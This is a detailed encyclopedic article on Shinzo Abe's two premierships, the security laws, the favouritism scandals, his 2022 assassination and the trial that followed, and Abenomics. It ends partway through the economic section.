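# Shinzo Abe: Career as Japanese Prime Minister and Host of the 2019 G20 in Osaka

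## Entry to parliament and the first premiership, 1993–2007

Shinzo Abe (21 September 1954 – 8 July 2022) was a conservative Japanese politician who served as prime minister for a year from 2006 to 2007 and again from 2012 to 2020. He held the office for a total of eight years and 267 days, longer than any other Japanese prime minister. He introduced an economic programme known as Abenomics and expanded what Japan's armed forces may do abroad. In 2019 he hosted the Osaka summit of the G20, the group of major economies, where he pressed for international rules on data and artificial intelligence.

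### The Diet and the Liberal Democratic Party

Japan's parliament, the Diet, has a lower chamber, the House of Representatives, and an upper one, the House of Councillors. Voters do not choose the prime minister directly. The Diet designates one, normally the leader of the largest party in the lower house, and the prime minister then appoints the cabinet, as the Embassy of Japan in Azerbaijan's *Governmental Structure* describes. According to Tokyo Review's *Japan Explained* (2019), the lower house can override the upper by a simple majority on budgets, treaties and the choice of prime minister, but it needs two-thirds for any other bill. A government that loses the upper house can therefore stay in office while finding it hard to pass ordinary laws. Councillors serve six years and half the seats come up every three, according to the Cabinet Secretariat, so a new prime minister may face a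 national vote within months. (The House of Councillors, in *参議院の対外的な活動における英語表記を「Senate」に* (2026), announced that it would start calling itself the "Senate" in English from October 2026.)

The Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), a conservative party founded in 1955, has governed Japan for most of the time since, and its president has usually been prime minister. For decades the real contest for that post was between factions, groups of LDP legislators who gathered around a senior politician, raised money and bargained for cabinet jobs. The electoral system helped sustain them. Each district elected several members but each voter had only one vote, so LDP candidates ran against one another and voters could not tell them apart by party.

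That system ended after the 1993 election. Its replacement combined single-member districts with a separate vote for a party, and the LDP also gave members outside the Diet more say in choosing its president. In *Japan's Political Mess* (January 2008), Pekkanen, Fujihira and colleagues argued that these changes weakened the faction bosses and made the leader's image matter far more in elections. They expected prime ministers to have higher highs and lower lows as a result, and Abe's first term had both.

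The factions proved durable. *Disbanding the LDP Factions No Easy Task* traces attempts to dissolve them back to 1963 and describes a loophole that kept them funded by letting them omit from their accounts the names of people who bought less than ¥200,000 of tickets to a fundraising party. A scandal over hidden funds finally broke up all but one. According to Jiji Press' *LDP's Aso Faction Grows to Record 60 Members* (2026), only the faction of Taro Aso, once Abe's rival for the leadership, remained by February 2026.

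### Family and early career

Abe came from one of the LDP's leading families. His maternal grandfather, Nobusuke Kishi, served in Japan's wartime cabinet, and the American occupation authorities imprisoned him as a suspected war criminal before releasing him. Kishi later helped found the party and became prime minister in 1957, but resigned in 1960 after mass protests over the security treaty with the United States. Abe regarded Kishi as his chief role model. He later wrote that hearing people call his grandfather a war criminal suspect had repelled him and might have drawn him to conservatism. His other grandfather, Kan Abe, was a wartime legislator who opposed the war.

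Shinzo Abe's father, Shintaro, was foreign minister in the 1980s and a strong candidate for prime minister until his death in 1991. Abe earned a degree in political science at Seikei University in Tokyo, studied for a time in California and worked at Kobe Steel before becoming his father's secretary in 1982. In July 1993 he ran for the lower house in Yamaguchi, the family's home prefecture in western Japan, and won the most votes of the four members elected from his district.

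Abe entered parliament in 1993, just as the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) lost power for the first time. The party returned to government in 1994 by forming a coalition with its old enemies, the Socialists, under a Socialist prime minister. Abe accepted the coalition but disliked its compromises. Over the following years he joined several groups of conservative legislators, including the parliamentary league of Nippon Kaigi, a nationalist lobby. He was most active in a group of younger members concerned with history teaching, and ran its secretariat. The group objected to accounts of Japan's past that they considered "masochistic", above all on the "comfort women", the women whom Japan's military used for sex in wartime brothels. Many of his later allies came from these groups.

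### The abductions and the road to office

Abe became famous for supporting the families of Japanese citizens whom North Korean agents had kidnapped in the 1970s and 1980s. He was among the politicians who took up the families' cause when it still had little official backing. In 1997 he raised it in the Diet and accused the government of neglecting its duty.

In 2002 Prime Minister Junichiro Koizumi flew to Pyongyang to meet the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Il. Abe, then deputy chief cabinet secretary, went with him and advised him not to sign anything unless Kim apologised. Kim admitted the abductions of Japanese citizens. North Korea said that some of the victims had died and let five survivors visit Japan, on the understanding that they would return. Abe argued that they should stay, and the government agreed, although his superior, Yasuo Fukuda, wanted to honour the deal. North Korea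 called this a breach of promise and talks stalled, but the decision made Abe a national figure.

Koizumi used that popularity in September 2003, when he made Abe secretary-general of the LDP, in charge of the party's organisation and elections, although Abe had never held a cabinet post. Abe kept the job for a year. In October 2005 he entered the cabinet as chief cabinet secretary, the government's coordinator and main spokesman, and in September 2006 he beat Aso and Sadakazu Tanigaki for the party presidency. He became prime minister on 26 September. At 52, he was the youngest since the war and the first born after it. His cabinet began with 71 percent approval in a newspaper poll that Pekkanen and colleagues cite, then the second-highest starting rating of any postwar government.

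### What he believed

Abe had set out his programme in a book, *Toward a Beautiful Country*, which sold more than half a million copies. Three days after taking office, he repeated much of it to the Diet in his *Policy Speech by Prime Minister Shinzo Abe to the 165th Session* (2006). He said that a country's constitution embodies its ideals and that Japan's dated from the years of military occupation. He wanted one that "befits a new era" and, as a first step, a law on how to amend the existing constitution.

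The most disputed part of the constitution is Article 9, which forbids Japan to maintain "land, sea, and air forces, as well as other war potential". Governments have long held that the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military in all but name, do not breach it. They had also held that it ruled out collective self-defence, which means using force to help an ally under attack when Japan itself is not. Abe promised to study specific cases in which Japan might need that right, citing missiles, terrorism and the working of the American alliance. The left-wing Japan Press Service, in *Abe in policy speech pledges to study exercise of the right*, saw the study as a path to using force abroad. Abe did not secure the right in his first term, but his second government passed laws allowing a limited form of collective self-defence.

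Abe said that morals and the desire to learn were declining, and that families and communities no longer taught children as they once had. He wanted pupils to value family, community and country, and he wanted to require teachers to renew their licences and schools to undergo outside inspection. Opponents saw this as a return to teaching nationalism as a school subject.

Wartime history caused Abe the most trouble abroad. He had opposed the 1993 Kono statement, in which the government accepted Japan's responsibility for the comfort women. In March 2007, while the US House of Representatives was considering a resolution on the subject, he said there had been "no coercion by the government in the narrow sense of the word", distinguishing between officials seizing women by force and other kinds of pressure or deceit. Critics saw this as a denial of what Japan had already admitted. The remark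 worsened the dispute in Washington, and in April Abe expressed remorse to President George W. Bush at Camp David. Pekkanen and colleagues count the dispute among the battles that Abe chose to fight and probably could not win.

### What the first government did

Abe inherited large majorities from Koizumi and used them to pass this programme. In December 2006 the Diet revised the Fundamental Law of Education, adding respect for tradition and love of country and hometown to the aims of schooling. It passed three more education laws in June 2007. Another law turned the Defense Agency into a full ministry, and overseas deployments became a core mission of the Self-Defense Forces. In May 2007 the Diet passed a referendum law, which set out for the first time how Japan would hold the national vote required for any constitutional amendment.

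Japan has not yet held a referendum on amending its constitution, which was still unchanged when Japan Today published *Path to amendment uncertain 80 years after promulgation of Japan Constitution* in November 2026. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi wanted a proposal "in sight" by early 2027. Her party, the LDP, had won two-thirds of the lower house in February, as PISM's *The LDP Achieves a Historic Victory in Japan's General Election* (2026) reported, but an amendment needs two-thirds of both houses before it goes to the voters. The voters are the harder obstacle if Sakaiya (2026), in *Rethinking Japan's Constitution for a New Era*, is right that most Japanese support stronger defences but do not share the LDP's view that Article 9 has to change.

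Abe was more flexible in foreign policy than his reputation suggested. Relations with China and South Korea had suffered under Koizumi, who kept visiting Yasukuni, the Tokyo shrine that honours Japan's war dead, including convicted war criminals. Abe refused to say whether he would visit the shrine. He made Beijing his first foreign destination, which no postwar prime minister had done before, and then went to Seoul.

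Abe also looked for partners beyond the American alliance, a policy known as "value-based diplomacy". Japan signed a security declaration with Australia in March 2007, and he visited India that August. The same year he started the Quadrilateral Security Dialogue, or Quad, which brought Japan, the United States, Australia and India together for security talks. Many observers saw it as a counterweight to China.

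### Innovation 25

His first policy speech also promised a long-term technology plan looking ahead to 2025. According to *What is "Innovation 25"?*, by the Prime Minister of Japan and His Cabinet, Abe created a ministerial post for the plan and appointed Takaichi, the future prime minister, to it. The Government of Japan issued the resulting *Long-term Strategic Guidelines "Innovation 25"* on 1 June 2007.

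The plan started from a forecast that the number of people aged 15 to 64 could fall by as much as 13.5 million by 2025, leaving two for each person over 64, down from 3.3 in 2005. Growth would then have to come from higher productivity and from more women and older people working. The planners wanted the state to stop steering particular industries and instead create conditions in which people with unusual ideas could succeed, which meant changing universities and regulations as well as funding research.

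They pictured Japan in 2025 as healthy, safe, open to varied ways of living, useful on global problems and open to the world. Robots with artificial intelligence, linked to a home network, would cut the time spent on housework. Telework would let parents earn while minding children, automatic translation would let anyone talk to anyone, and monitoring systems in every neighbourhood would help prevent crime. Telework and automatic translation did arrive, but robots that take over the housework are still uncommon in homes, and the hope that there would be "virtually no deaths" from car accidents has not come true.

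Abe told the science and technology council that the fiscal 2008 budget would be the first drawn up to promote the Innovation 25 programme, according to a Cabinet Office record of the meeting, but he left office before that fiscal year began. His second government's strategy returned to the idea of using technology to offset a shrinking workforce.

### Why it fell

Voters had other priorities. In a *Yomiuri Shimbun* poll of October 2006, in which people could choose several, 59.2 percent chose social security, 50.6 percent the economy and jobs, and 5.7 percent constitutional reform. The figures had barely changed by August 2007. Pekkanen and colleagues, who report the poll, conclude that Abe used the stronger powers of a modern prime minister to push laws through from the top, but was much less good at persuading the public that those laws mattered. His economic proposals, which included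 help for people who had lost jobs or failed in business, made little impression. He also weakened his claim to be continuing reform by readmitting 11 legislators whom Koizumi had expelled for opposing the privatisation of the post office.

In the scandals that followed, five ministers resigned within the year, and the agriculture minister, Toshikatsu Matsuoka, killed himself amid questions about his political funds. The health minister stayed in his post after calling women "child-bearing machines".

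The pension affair did wider damage because it affected almost everyone. In the spring of 2007 the public learned that the Social Insurance Agency had lost track of more than 50 million pension records, leaving people unsure whether they would receive the pensions they had paid for. Abe had promised in his first speech to rebuild the agency from scratch. But when the opposition Democratic Party of Japan questioned him in the Diet, he seemed slow to respond and said he wanted to avoid alarming the public.

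In the upper house election on 29 July 2007, 121 of the 242 seats were contested. Abe's coalition with New Komeito, a smaller party with Buddhist roots, needed to win 64 of them to keep its majority, according to Reuters' *Japan's Prime Minister Shinzo Abe's ruling bloc suffers crushing defeat at polls*. The LDP won 37, a result that Lam (2007), in *Japan's 2007 Upper House Election*, attributed mainly to the pension records and Abe's choice of ministers. The Democrats won 60, according to Cazzaniga's *Election defeat marks Abe's political future*. They did unusually well in the countryside, the LDP's old stronghold. Incomes there had stagnated for years, and the LDP was campaigning on the slogan "Make Growth Real".

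LDP prime minister Ryutaro Hashimoto had resigned in 1998 after the party won 44 seats, as The Financial Express recalled in *Japan's LDP heads for election defeat*, but Abe stayed in office. He reshuffled his cabinet in August, and his new agriculture minister resigned over a financial scandal within days.

The last fight was over an anti-terrorism law that allowed Japanese ships in the Indian Ocean to support the American-led campaign in Afghanistan. The law was about to expire, and the Democrats, under Ichiro Ozawa, could now block its renewal in the upper house. In Sydney in September, Abe staked his job on continuing the mission. He announced his resignation on 12 September, two days after a policy speech in which he promised to carry on and just before opposition leaders were due to question him.

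At that *Press Conference by Prime Minister Shinzo Abe* (2007), Abe blamed the deadlock for his resignation. He said that Ozawa had refused to meet him and that a new leader might do better. One reporter pointed out that the coalition could pass a law again in the lower house, where it had the necessary two-thirds majority. Abe replied that a new law would take too long and the ships would probably have to stop in the meantime. He did not mention his health, although senior officials were already calling it a factor, according to Mail & Guardian's *Japan PM Abe quits after year of scandal, crisis* (2007).

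From hospital on 24 September, Abe (2007) gave a different account, saying that illness was the main reason for his resignation and that he had already decided to resign when he asked Ozawa for the meeting. His doctor, Toshifumi Hibi of Keio University, said that exhaustion had caused functional dyspepsia, a stomach disorder, and that gastroenteritis on Abe's foreign trips had made it worse. He said Abe had lost five kilograms, but did not mention ulcerative colitis, the chronic bowel disease Abe had had since he was 17.

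The illness explains the strange timing of Abe's resignation better than Ozawa's refusal does. Pekkanen and colleagues judge that he had largely lost his ability to govern with the July election, so he had little left to lose by resigning. The cabinet resigned on 25 September, and Fukuda, who had lost the argument over the abductees five years earlier, succeeded Abe the next day. Abe kept his seat in the Diet and said he meant to stand again.

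## The second premiership, resignation and assassination, 2012–2022

### The comeback

The Democrats took power from the LDP in 2009, but by the autumn of 2012 defections were shrinking their lower house majority. Members were leaving over nuclear power and Prime Minister Yoshihiko Noda's support for raising the consumption tax from 5 to 10 percent. The LDP chose a new leader on 26 September. Koga recalls in *Memories of Abe Shinzō* that many people had dismissed Abe as finished after his first government. Abe came second of five candidates in the first round, behind Shigeru Ishiba, a former defence minister popular with ordinary party members. Only Diet members voted in the runoff, which Abe won by 108 votes to 89.

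Noda called an election for 16 December. The LDP won in a landslide, and Abe became prime minister again on 26 December. He then led the party to victory in five more national elections.

| Election | House | Seats contested | LDP | Komeito |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 December 2012 | Lower | 480 | 294 | 31 |
| 21 July 2013 | Upper | 121 | 65 | 11 |
| 14 December 2014 | Lower | 475 | 291 | 35 |
| 10 July 2016 | Upper | 121 | 56 | 14 |
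| 22 October 2017 | Lower | 465 | 284 | 29 |
| 21 July 2019 | Upper | 124 | 57 | 14 |

The 2013 election helped Abe govern more than any other, because it gave his coalition control of the upper house. Losing that house in 2007 had severely weakened his first government.

The seat totals exaggerate Abe's popularity. In 2012 the LDP won 237 of the 300 single-member districts with 43 percent of the vote, because several new parties split the vote against it. Turnout in 2014 fell below 53 percent, a record low at the time. Abe called both the 2014 and 2017 elections early, when his opponents were unprepared. In 2017 the main opposition party broke up weeks before the vote. Its leader sent his candidates to run for a new party under Yuriko Koike, the governor of Tokyo. The liberals she turned away founded another party.

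Abe also faced little opposition inside the LDP. He was re-elected party president unopposed in 2015. The party then changed its rules to allow a third consecutive term, and he beat Ishiba again in 2018. In *安倍长期执政的政治性因素及其遗产* (2020), Wang Xinsheng, a historian at Peking University, attributes Abe's long tenure to the weak opposition, the absence of a party rival, and Abe's own efforts to enlarge the powers of the prime minister's office and manage the media. API's *Project Outline*, which introduces a Japanese think tank's review of the government, likewise cites strong leadership from the prime minister's office, as well as skill in party politics and big election wins.

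### Control from the prime minister's office

Ministries had traditionally drafted policy, and LDP committees had bargained over it before it reached the cabinet. Abe moved more of those decisions into his own office. In December 2013 he set up the National Security Council, in which the prime minister meets regularly with the chief cabinet secretary and the foreign and defence ministers. A permanent staff drawn from several ministries prepares its work. The same month the Diet passed a secrecy law with prison terms of up to ten years for officials who leak designated secrets. The government said allies would not share intelligence without it, while journalists' groups feared officials could use it to hide embarrassing facts.

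Abe's government established the Cabinet Bureau of Personnel Affairs in May 2014. Until then, ministries had largely chosen their own top officials, subject to the cabinet's approval. The bureau gave the prime minister and the chief cabinet secretary, Yoshihide Suga, a direct say in appointments to about 600 senior posts, so an official's promotion now depended on them as well as on colleagues.

In *「官邸主導」功罪相半ば 族議員消滅、「忖度」横行* (2020), the political scientist Tomoaki Iwai told Jiji Press that earlier prime ministers could do little without consulting their party, and that Abe had made top-down leadership into a system. But Iwai also thought that officials had become agents of the prime minister's office, and he wanted a way to guarantee their neutrality. The Japanese word for this problem is *sontaku*, which means guessing what a superior wants and doing it without being told. Wang thought the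 system needed a strong leader, and that under a weak one it could cause confusion in the LDP and make the government unstable.

His point about the media is harder to measure. In a much-quoted statement to the Diet in February 2016, Sanae Takaichi, then the minister responsible for broadcasting, said the government could order off the air any broadcaster that repeatedly ignored the legal duty of political fairness. She said she was stating existing law, but critics took it as a threat. The government never used the power.

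### Collective self-defence

Abe first used his authority to return to a question he had left unfinished in 2007, whether Japan could use force to defend an ally. The lawyers of the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, whose reading of the constitution governments normally follow, had long said it could not. In August 2013 Abe broke with custom by appointing Ichiro Komatsu, a diplomat who favoured a change, to head the bureau. On 1 July 2014, after months of bargaining with Komeito, the cabinet adopted a new interpretation of Article 9.

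Under this interpretation, Japan may use force for another country only if an attack on a country with close ties to Japan threatens Japan's own survival and poses a clear danger of overturning its people's rights to life, liberty and the pursuit of happiness. Force must be the only suitable way to deal with the danger, and Japan must use no more than necessary. This is narrower than international law, which lets a state defend any state that suffers an armed attack and asks for help.

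The Diet wrote the change into law on 19 September 2015, and the laws took effect the following March. They also permit several things short of fighting for an ally:

- The Self-Defense Forces can give foreign troops fuel, ammunition and other support, away from active combat, when events anywhere in the world could seriously affect Japan's security.
- They can protect American ships and aircraft that are helping to defend Japan.
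- On peacekeeping missions they can use weapons to rescue aid workers and others under attack.

The government normally needs the Diet's approval before a major deployment, though in an emergency it can usually seek approval afterwards.

Abe argued that the old rule could wreck the alliance at the moment Japan needed it. If North Korea attacked an American ship watching for missiles aimed at Japan, Japanese sailors nearby might have had to do nothing. He said closer cooperation would make such an attack less likely.

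Opponents had two main objections. The better one was that the cabinet had in effect amended the constitution without the Diet vote and referendum that an amendment requires. In June 2015 three constitutional scholars, including Yasuo Hasebe, whom the LDP itself had invited, told a Diet commission that the bills were unconstitutional. Tens of thousands of people, many of them students, protested outside the Diet. The other objection was that "survival" is vague and the government decides what threatens it. Abe strengthened this objection by suggesting that mines blocking oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz might qualify as such a threat, though he later played the example down. Courts later dismissed a series of lawsuits against the laws, mostly without deciding whether the laws were constitutional.

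### Why the constitution did not change

In May 2017 Abe also proposed amending Article 9 of the constitution, keeping both existing paragraphs and adding a sentence that recognised the Self-Defense Forces, to take effect by 2020. His supporters said this would merely settle the status of a force that most Japanese accepted but many scholars still considered illegal. Opponents replied that a later clause could override an earlier one, so the addition might loosen the limits on the military. They also questioned why a referendum was needed if the amendment would change nothing.

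Abe failed to amend the constitution even though parties open to some amendment held two-thirds of both houses after the 2016 election. These parties did not agree on what to change. Komeito was wary of touching Article 9, and others cared more about free education or local government. Opposition parties stalled the Diet's constitutional commissions, which by custom proceeded by consensus, and the scandals gave them more reason to refuse to cooperate. Abe could have forced a vote, but he would have risked losing Komeito's support and then the referendum. In July 2019 the parties favouring amendment fell four seats short of two-thirds in the upper house, and the pandemic ended the remaining chance of amendment.

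The security laws had probably also made amendment less urgent, since Abe had already obtained much of the military cooperation he wanted without it. Voters rarely named the constitution as a priority in polls.

### The Indo-Pacific, China and South Korea

Abe's best-known foreign policy idea grew out of the partnerships he had started in his first term. In August 2016, at a conference on African development in Nairobi, he proposed a "free and open Indo-Pacific", treating the coasts from East Africa to the Pacific as one region. Japan would promote free navigation, the rule of law and trade there, finance ports and railways, and help coastal states patrol their waters. The United States adopted the phrase in 2017, and the four countries of the Quad, which had stopped meeting in 2008, resumed their talks that November.

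Supporters credited Abe with giving smaller countries an alternative to Chinese loans and with keeping the United States engaged in Asia. Chinese officials called the policy containment. Some Southeast Asian governments worried about having to choose a side, and in 2018 Japan began to call it a "vision" instead of a "strategy".

Relations with China were poor when Abe returned, mainly because of the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. He worsened them on 26 December 2013 by visiting the Yasukuni Shrine, which he had avoided as prime minister in 2006–07. He said he had gone to honour the dead and to pledge that Japan would never again wage war, and his supporters argued that no foreign government should decide how Japan mourned. China and South Korea protested, as did many Japanese, because war criminals are among those honoured there. The American embassy said it was "disappointed".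 Abe did not go again while in office.

His approach to Beijing then became more practical. He met President Xi Jinping in November 2014, after the two governments acknowledged that they had different views on the tensions around the islands. In October 2018 he made the first official visit to China by a Japanese prime minister in seven years. The two governments planned a state visit by Xi for spring 2020 but postponed it because of the pandemic.

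On 28 December 2015, Abe reached an agreement with South Korea over the comfort women. Japan accepted that its military had been involved, Abe offered an apology, and his government gave ¥1 billion to a South Korean foundation for the survivors. Both governments called the settlement "final and irreversible".

The agreement had considerable merits. Abe, a conservative who had once opposed the Kono statement, had apologised and used public money, and most of the surviving women accepted payments. But the South Korean government had not properly consulted the survivors beforehand, and some of them rejected money that Japan refused to call legal compensation. Nationalists in Japan thought Abe had conceded too much. In October 2018 South Korea's Supreme Court ordered a Japanese steelmaker to compensate wartime forced labourers, a claim that Japan considered settled by a 1965 treaty. The next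 month President Moon Jae-in's government announced that it would close the foundation. Japan restricted exports of chipmaking materials to South Korea in 2019, and relations were at their worst in decades when Abe left office.

### The favouritism scandals

From 2017, opposition parties accused Abe's government of doing favours for his friends and then hiding the evidence. The Japanese press combined the names of the first two cases into "Mori-Kake".

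Moritomo Gakuen ran a nationalist kindergarten in Osaka. In 2016 it paid ¥134 million for state land on which to build a primary school, although an appraisal had valued the site at ¥956 million. Officials attributed the discount to the cost of removing buried rubbish, but the Board of Audit, which checks government spending, found their grounds inadequate. Abe's wife, Akie, was to be the school's honorary principal. Abe told the Diet in February 2017 that he would resign if he or his wife had any connection to the sale.

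The Finance Ministry later admitted altering 14 documents about the deal and removing references to her. Toshio Akagi, an official who had protested against orders to change them, killed himself in March 2018. Prosecutors charged none of the officials. Investigators did not show that Abe ordered either the discount or the alterations. Jiji treats the case as an effect of *sontaku*, which would explain how officials could have protected him without instructions.

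Kake Gakuen, a school operator, belonged to the family of Kotaro Kake, an old friend of Abe's. In 2017 the government let it open Japan's first new veterinary faculty in 52 years, in a deregulated zone. Education Ministry papers described the plan as the "prime minister's intent", and the ministry's former top official, Kihei Maekawa, confirmed that the papers were genuine. Abe said he had given no instructions, and nobody proved otherwise, although the papers showed that officials believed they were acting on his wishes.

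The cherry blossom parties were annual state-funded receptions. The guest list grew under Abe to about 18,000 in 2019 and included hundreds of his supporters from Yamaguchi. Officials shredded the 2019 list soon after an opposition legislator asked about it. Abe repeatedly and falsely told the Diet that his office had not subsidised dinners for those supporters on the eve of the party. In December 2020, after he had left office, a court fined his secretary for failing to report about ¥30 million in income and spending on the dinners. Prosecutors did not charge Abe, who apologised and said he had not known. The lower house's research office counted at least 118 statements by him that did not match the facts.

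### The pandemic and the second resignation

On 27 February 2020, Abe asked schools to close because of Covid-19, and in March he agreed to postpone the Tokyo Olympics. He declared a state of emergency in seven prefectures on 7 April and extended it to the whole country nine days later. Japanese law let governors ask people to stay at home but did not let them punish those who went out. Most people complied, and by the end of August Japan had recorded about 1,200 deaths from the disease, far fewer than most other large rich countries.

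Many people thought Abe had declared the COVID-19 state of emergency too late, and they mocked his decision to send two cloth masks to each household. In May 2020, after an online protest spread quickly, he also dropped a bill that would have let the cabinet keep senior prosecutors in their posts past retirement age. Critics believed he wanted to protect a prosecutor friendly to the government.

On 28 August, four days after setting the record for the longest unbroken term, Abe announced that he would resign because his ulcerative colitis had returned. This time he named the disease at once. McNeill, who edited a set of essays on Abe for the *Asia-Pacific Journal*, mentions falling approval as well as ill health, but Abe still had a large majority and no rival strong enough to remove him. Suga succeeded him on 16 September. Abe stayed in the Diet, took over the LDP's largest faction in 2021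 and, according to Koga, remained a major force in politics.

### The killing in Nara

On 8 July 2022, at about 11:30 a.m., Abe was speaking outside Yamato-Saidaiji Station in Nara in support of an upper house candidate. Tetsuya Yamagami, a 41-year-old former member of the navy, walked up behind him and fired a homemade gun twice. The second shot hit Abe, who died that afternoon at the age of 67. He was the first serving or former Japanese prime minister to be assassinated since before the Second World War.

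Police had left the road behind Abe almost unguarded. The National Police Agency's review found that Nara officers had largely copied the security plan for another politician's speech at the same place and had failed to notice Yamagami approaching. No bodyguard shielded Abe or pulled him down in the less than three seconds between the shots. The heads of the national agency and the Nara police resigned, and the agency began checking local protection plans in advance.

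Yamagami resented the Unification Church, a South Korean religious movement that pressed followers in Japan for huge donations. His mother joined in about 1991, gave it roughly ¥100 million and went bankrupt. Chan (2026), in *不服無期徒刑判決？*, summarises the Nara court's account of what followed. Yamagami's anger grew after his brother's suicide, and he planned to attack the church's leaders. In about 2021 he watched a video message that Abe had sent to an event held by an affiliated group, and worried that a former prime minister's support would make the church look respectable. He continued to think about Abe, but made him the target only in July 2022, when he did not know when any church leader would next visit Japan. He followed Abe to Okayama on 7 July, found no opportunity to attack, and learned on the way home that Abe would be in Nara the next day.

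Prime Minister Fumio Kishida gave Abe a state funeral on 27 September, the first for a former prime minister since 1967. About 4,300 people were expected, 700 of them from abroad. Kishida cited Abe's long service and standing overseas, and said Japan must show it would not give in to violence. Most respondents in opinion polls opposed the funeral. Critics pointed out that no law provided for one and that the cabinet had approved it without a Diet vote, and many did not want to spend about ¥1.2 billion of public money honouring such a divisive politician.

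### The church and the trial

The killing drew attention to links between the church and the LDP that went back to Kishi, who had shared the movement's anti-communism. An LDP survey in September 2022 found that 179 of the party's 379 Diet members had had some contact with the church or its affiliates, from sending greetings to accepting election help. The survey relied on legislators' own reports, and the party did not investigate Abe, whose ties had attracted the most interest. Kishida said Abe's death limited what anyone could learn.

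The Diet passed a law against abusive fundraising that December, and in October 2023 the government asked a court to dissolve the church. The Tokyo High Court upheld a dissolution order in March 2026. The Supreme Court rejected the church's final appeal on 22 June, calling dissolution "necessary and unavoidable", according to Kobe Shimbun's *旧統一教会の解散命令確定 最高裁、特別抗告棄却* (2026). The judges held that years of organised, high-pressure fundraising had seriously harmed the public interest and that the order did not violate religious freedom, according to the Central News Agency's *前統一教會高額捐款勸募嚴重損害公共利益 日本最高法院判決解散* (2026). Dissolution removes the church's legal status and tax benefits but does not stop its members from worshipping. Liquidators are using its assets to repay victims.

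Yamagami admitted the killing when his trial opened in October 2025. His lawyers asked for no more than 20 years in prison because of his upbringing, while prosecutors stressed his long preparation and the danger to the crowd. On 21 January 2026 the Nara District Court sentenced him to life imprisonment. It found no fault in Abe and ruled that Yamagami's childhood had not greatly influenced the crime, as Kansai TV reported in *安倍元総理銃撃事件 山上被告側が「控訴趣意書」提出 旧統一教会と安倍元総理の“関係”をより詳しく主張し量刑を争う方針*.

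The defence appealed, and on 1 October 2026 it filed its detailed arguments with the Osaka High Court. It contends that Abe's closeness to the church helped to trigger the attack. Kansai TV notes that by the time Abe left office in 2020, court rulings and other records had already exposed 98 percent of the harm on which the Tokyo High Court based the church's dissolution, yet his government never sought to dissolve it. In 2015 his government had allowed the church to change its name. These facts make Yamagami's view of Abe easier to understand, but they do not refute the finding that he chose Abe because his first targets were out of reach. The appeal was still pending on 25 November, when his lawyers briefed reporters on the coming hearings (Eito Suzuki, 2026, *安倍晋三元首相銃撃事件の控訴戦略は？*).

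### Takaichi and Hattori's biography

Abe backed Takaichi when she first ran for the LDP leadership in 2021. She came third, and few people took her chances seriously, as Takao Yamada (2026) recalls in *「戦後は80年で終わった」謎を解く*. She became prime minister in October 2025 and won a landslide election victory the following February.

Takaichi has kept Abe's Indo-Pacific policy and his aim of amending Article 9, and her economic programme borrows from Abenomics. She also brought forward the goal of spending 2 percent of national income on defence, which Abe had urged after leaving office. In November 2025 she told the Diet that a Chinese use of force against Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which is the condition the 2015 laws set for fighting alongside an ally. As prime minister, Abe had avoided being so specific. China responded to her statement by discouraging travel to Japan and stopping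 seafood imports.

She also faces fewer restraints than he did. Komeito, which had insisted on narrow conditions in 2014, left the coalition just before she took office. Her new coalition partner, the Japan Innovation Party, wants to delete Article 9's ban on armed forces.

In *安倍晋三*, a short biography published in June 2026, the historian Ryuji Hattori presents Abe as a politician of confrontation and weighs the merits and faults of that approach. The magazine *Toyo Keizai* summarised the judgement as bold conceptions and fragile execution in its headline for Hasegawa's interview with Hattori, *大胆な構想と運用の脆さ､安倍晋三の全人像を描く 『安倍晋三 平成･令和の光と闇』服部龍二氏に聞く* (2026). The agreement with South Korea fits that description well. Abe took a political risk to make it, but it depended on a government in Seoul that was out of office within 18 months.

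## Abenomics and its technology strategy

When Abe returned to office in December 2012, consumer prices had mostly been flat or falling since the late 1990s, and Japan's working-age population was shrinking. His response, Abenomics, had three "arrows": monetary easing to end deflation, government spending to support demand, and structural reform to help a smaller workforce produce more.

### Why falling prices were a problem

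Deflation makes debt more expensive. A company deciding whether to borrow cares about the real interest rate, which is the rate it pays minus the inflation it expects. If it pays 1 percent and expects prices to fall by 1 percent a year, its real rate is 2 percent. Central banks usually revive a weak economy by cutting interest rates, but the Bank of Japan's rate was already close to zero. The Bank could still lower the real rate if people came to expect higher prices. If the company expected 2 percent inflation, the same loan would have a real rate of minus 1 percent.

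Expectations about wages and prices had become very hard to shift. Kazuo Ueda, who became the Bank's governor in 2023, explained why in *Achievement of the 2 Percent Price Stability Target and Japan's Economy* (2024). After an asset bubble burst in the early 1990s, companies expected less growth and became cautious. Cheap imports and a strong yen also held prices down. Customers grew sensitive to any price increase, so companies cut labour costs instead, and Japanese society put keeping jobs ahead of raising pay. In time most people took it for granted that wages and prices would not change.

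Japan's population was also ageing. The working-age population fell by about 4.5 million in Abe's first six years back in office, so the economy could grow only if a larger share of people worked or each worker produced more.

### Monetary easing

Abe pressed the Bank of Japan for "unlimited" easing as soon as he had won the election. In the *Joint Statement of the Government and the Bank of Japan* (2013), issued on 22 January, the Bank set a 2 percent inflation target and promised to reach it "at the earliest possible time". The government promised structural reform and a sustainable budget in return. Abe said the new approach could be called a "regime change", according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan. Morgan pointed out in *The Bank of Japan's new monetary policy framework* that the Bank had not committed to a deadline.

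Haruhiko Kuroda, whom Abe chose as governor of the Bank of Japan in spring 2013, set a deadline of about two years for reaching the Bank's 2 percent inflation target. In April 2013 the Bank began buying government bonds with newly created money, adding about ¥50 trillion a year to its holdings, and it raised the pace to ¥80 trillion in October 2014. Heavy buying pushes up bond prices and so lowers long-term interest rates. Kuroda also hoped the scale of the purchases would convince people that prices would rise. The yen fell from about 80 to the dollar in the autumn of 2012 to about 120 in 2015, which raised exporters' profits and the cost of imports.

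Inflation was back around zero by early 2016, and the Bank tried two further measures. In January it announced a negative interest rate, a charge of 0.1 percent on part of the money that commercial banks kept with it, to encourage them to lend or invest instead. This reduced banks' profits and helped push even ten-year bond yields below zero, which hurt insurers and pension funds. In September the Bank therefore adopted yield curve control, buying as many bonds as needed to keep the ten-year yield at about zero. According to investingLive's *Bank of Japan comprehensive review on past monetary easing steps* (2024), the Bank later estimated that it had lowered long-term rates by about one percentage point since 2016.

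### Spending and the consumption tax

The second arrow began with a stimulus package of about ¥10 trillion in January 2013. Public works spending grew 8.6 percent in real terms in the fiscal year that started that April, according to *Six Years in Office*, Nippon.com's assessment of the government.

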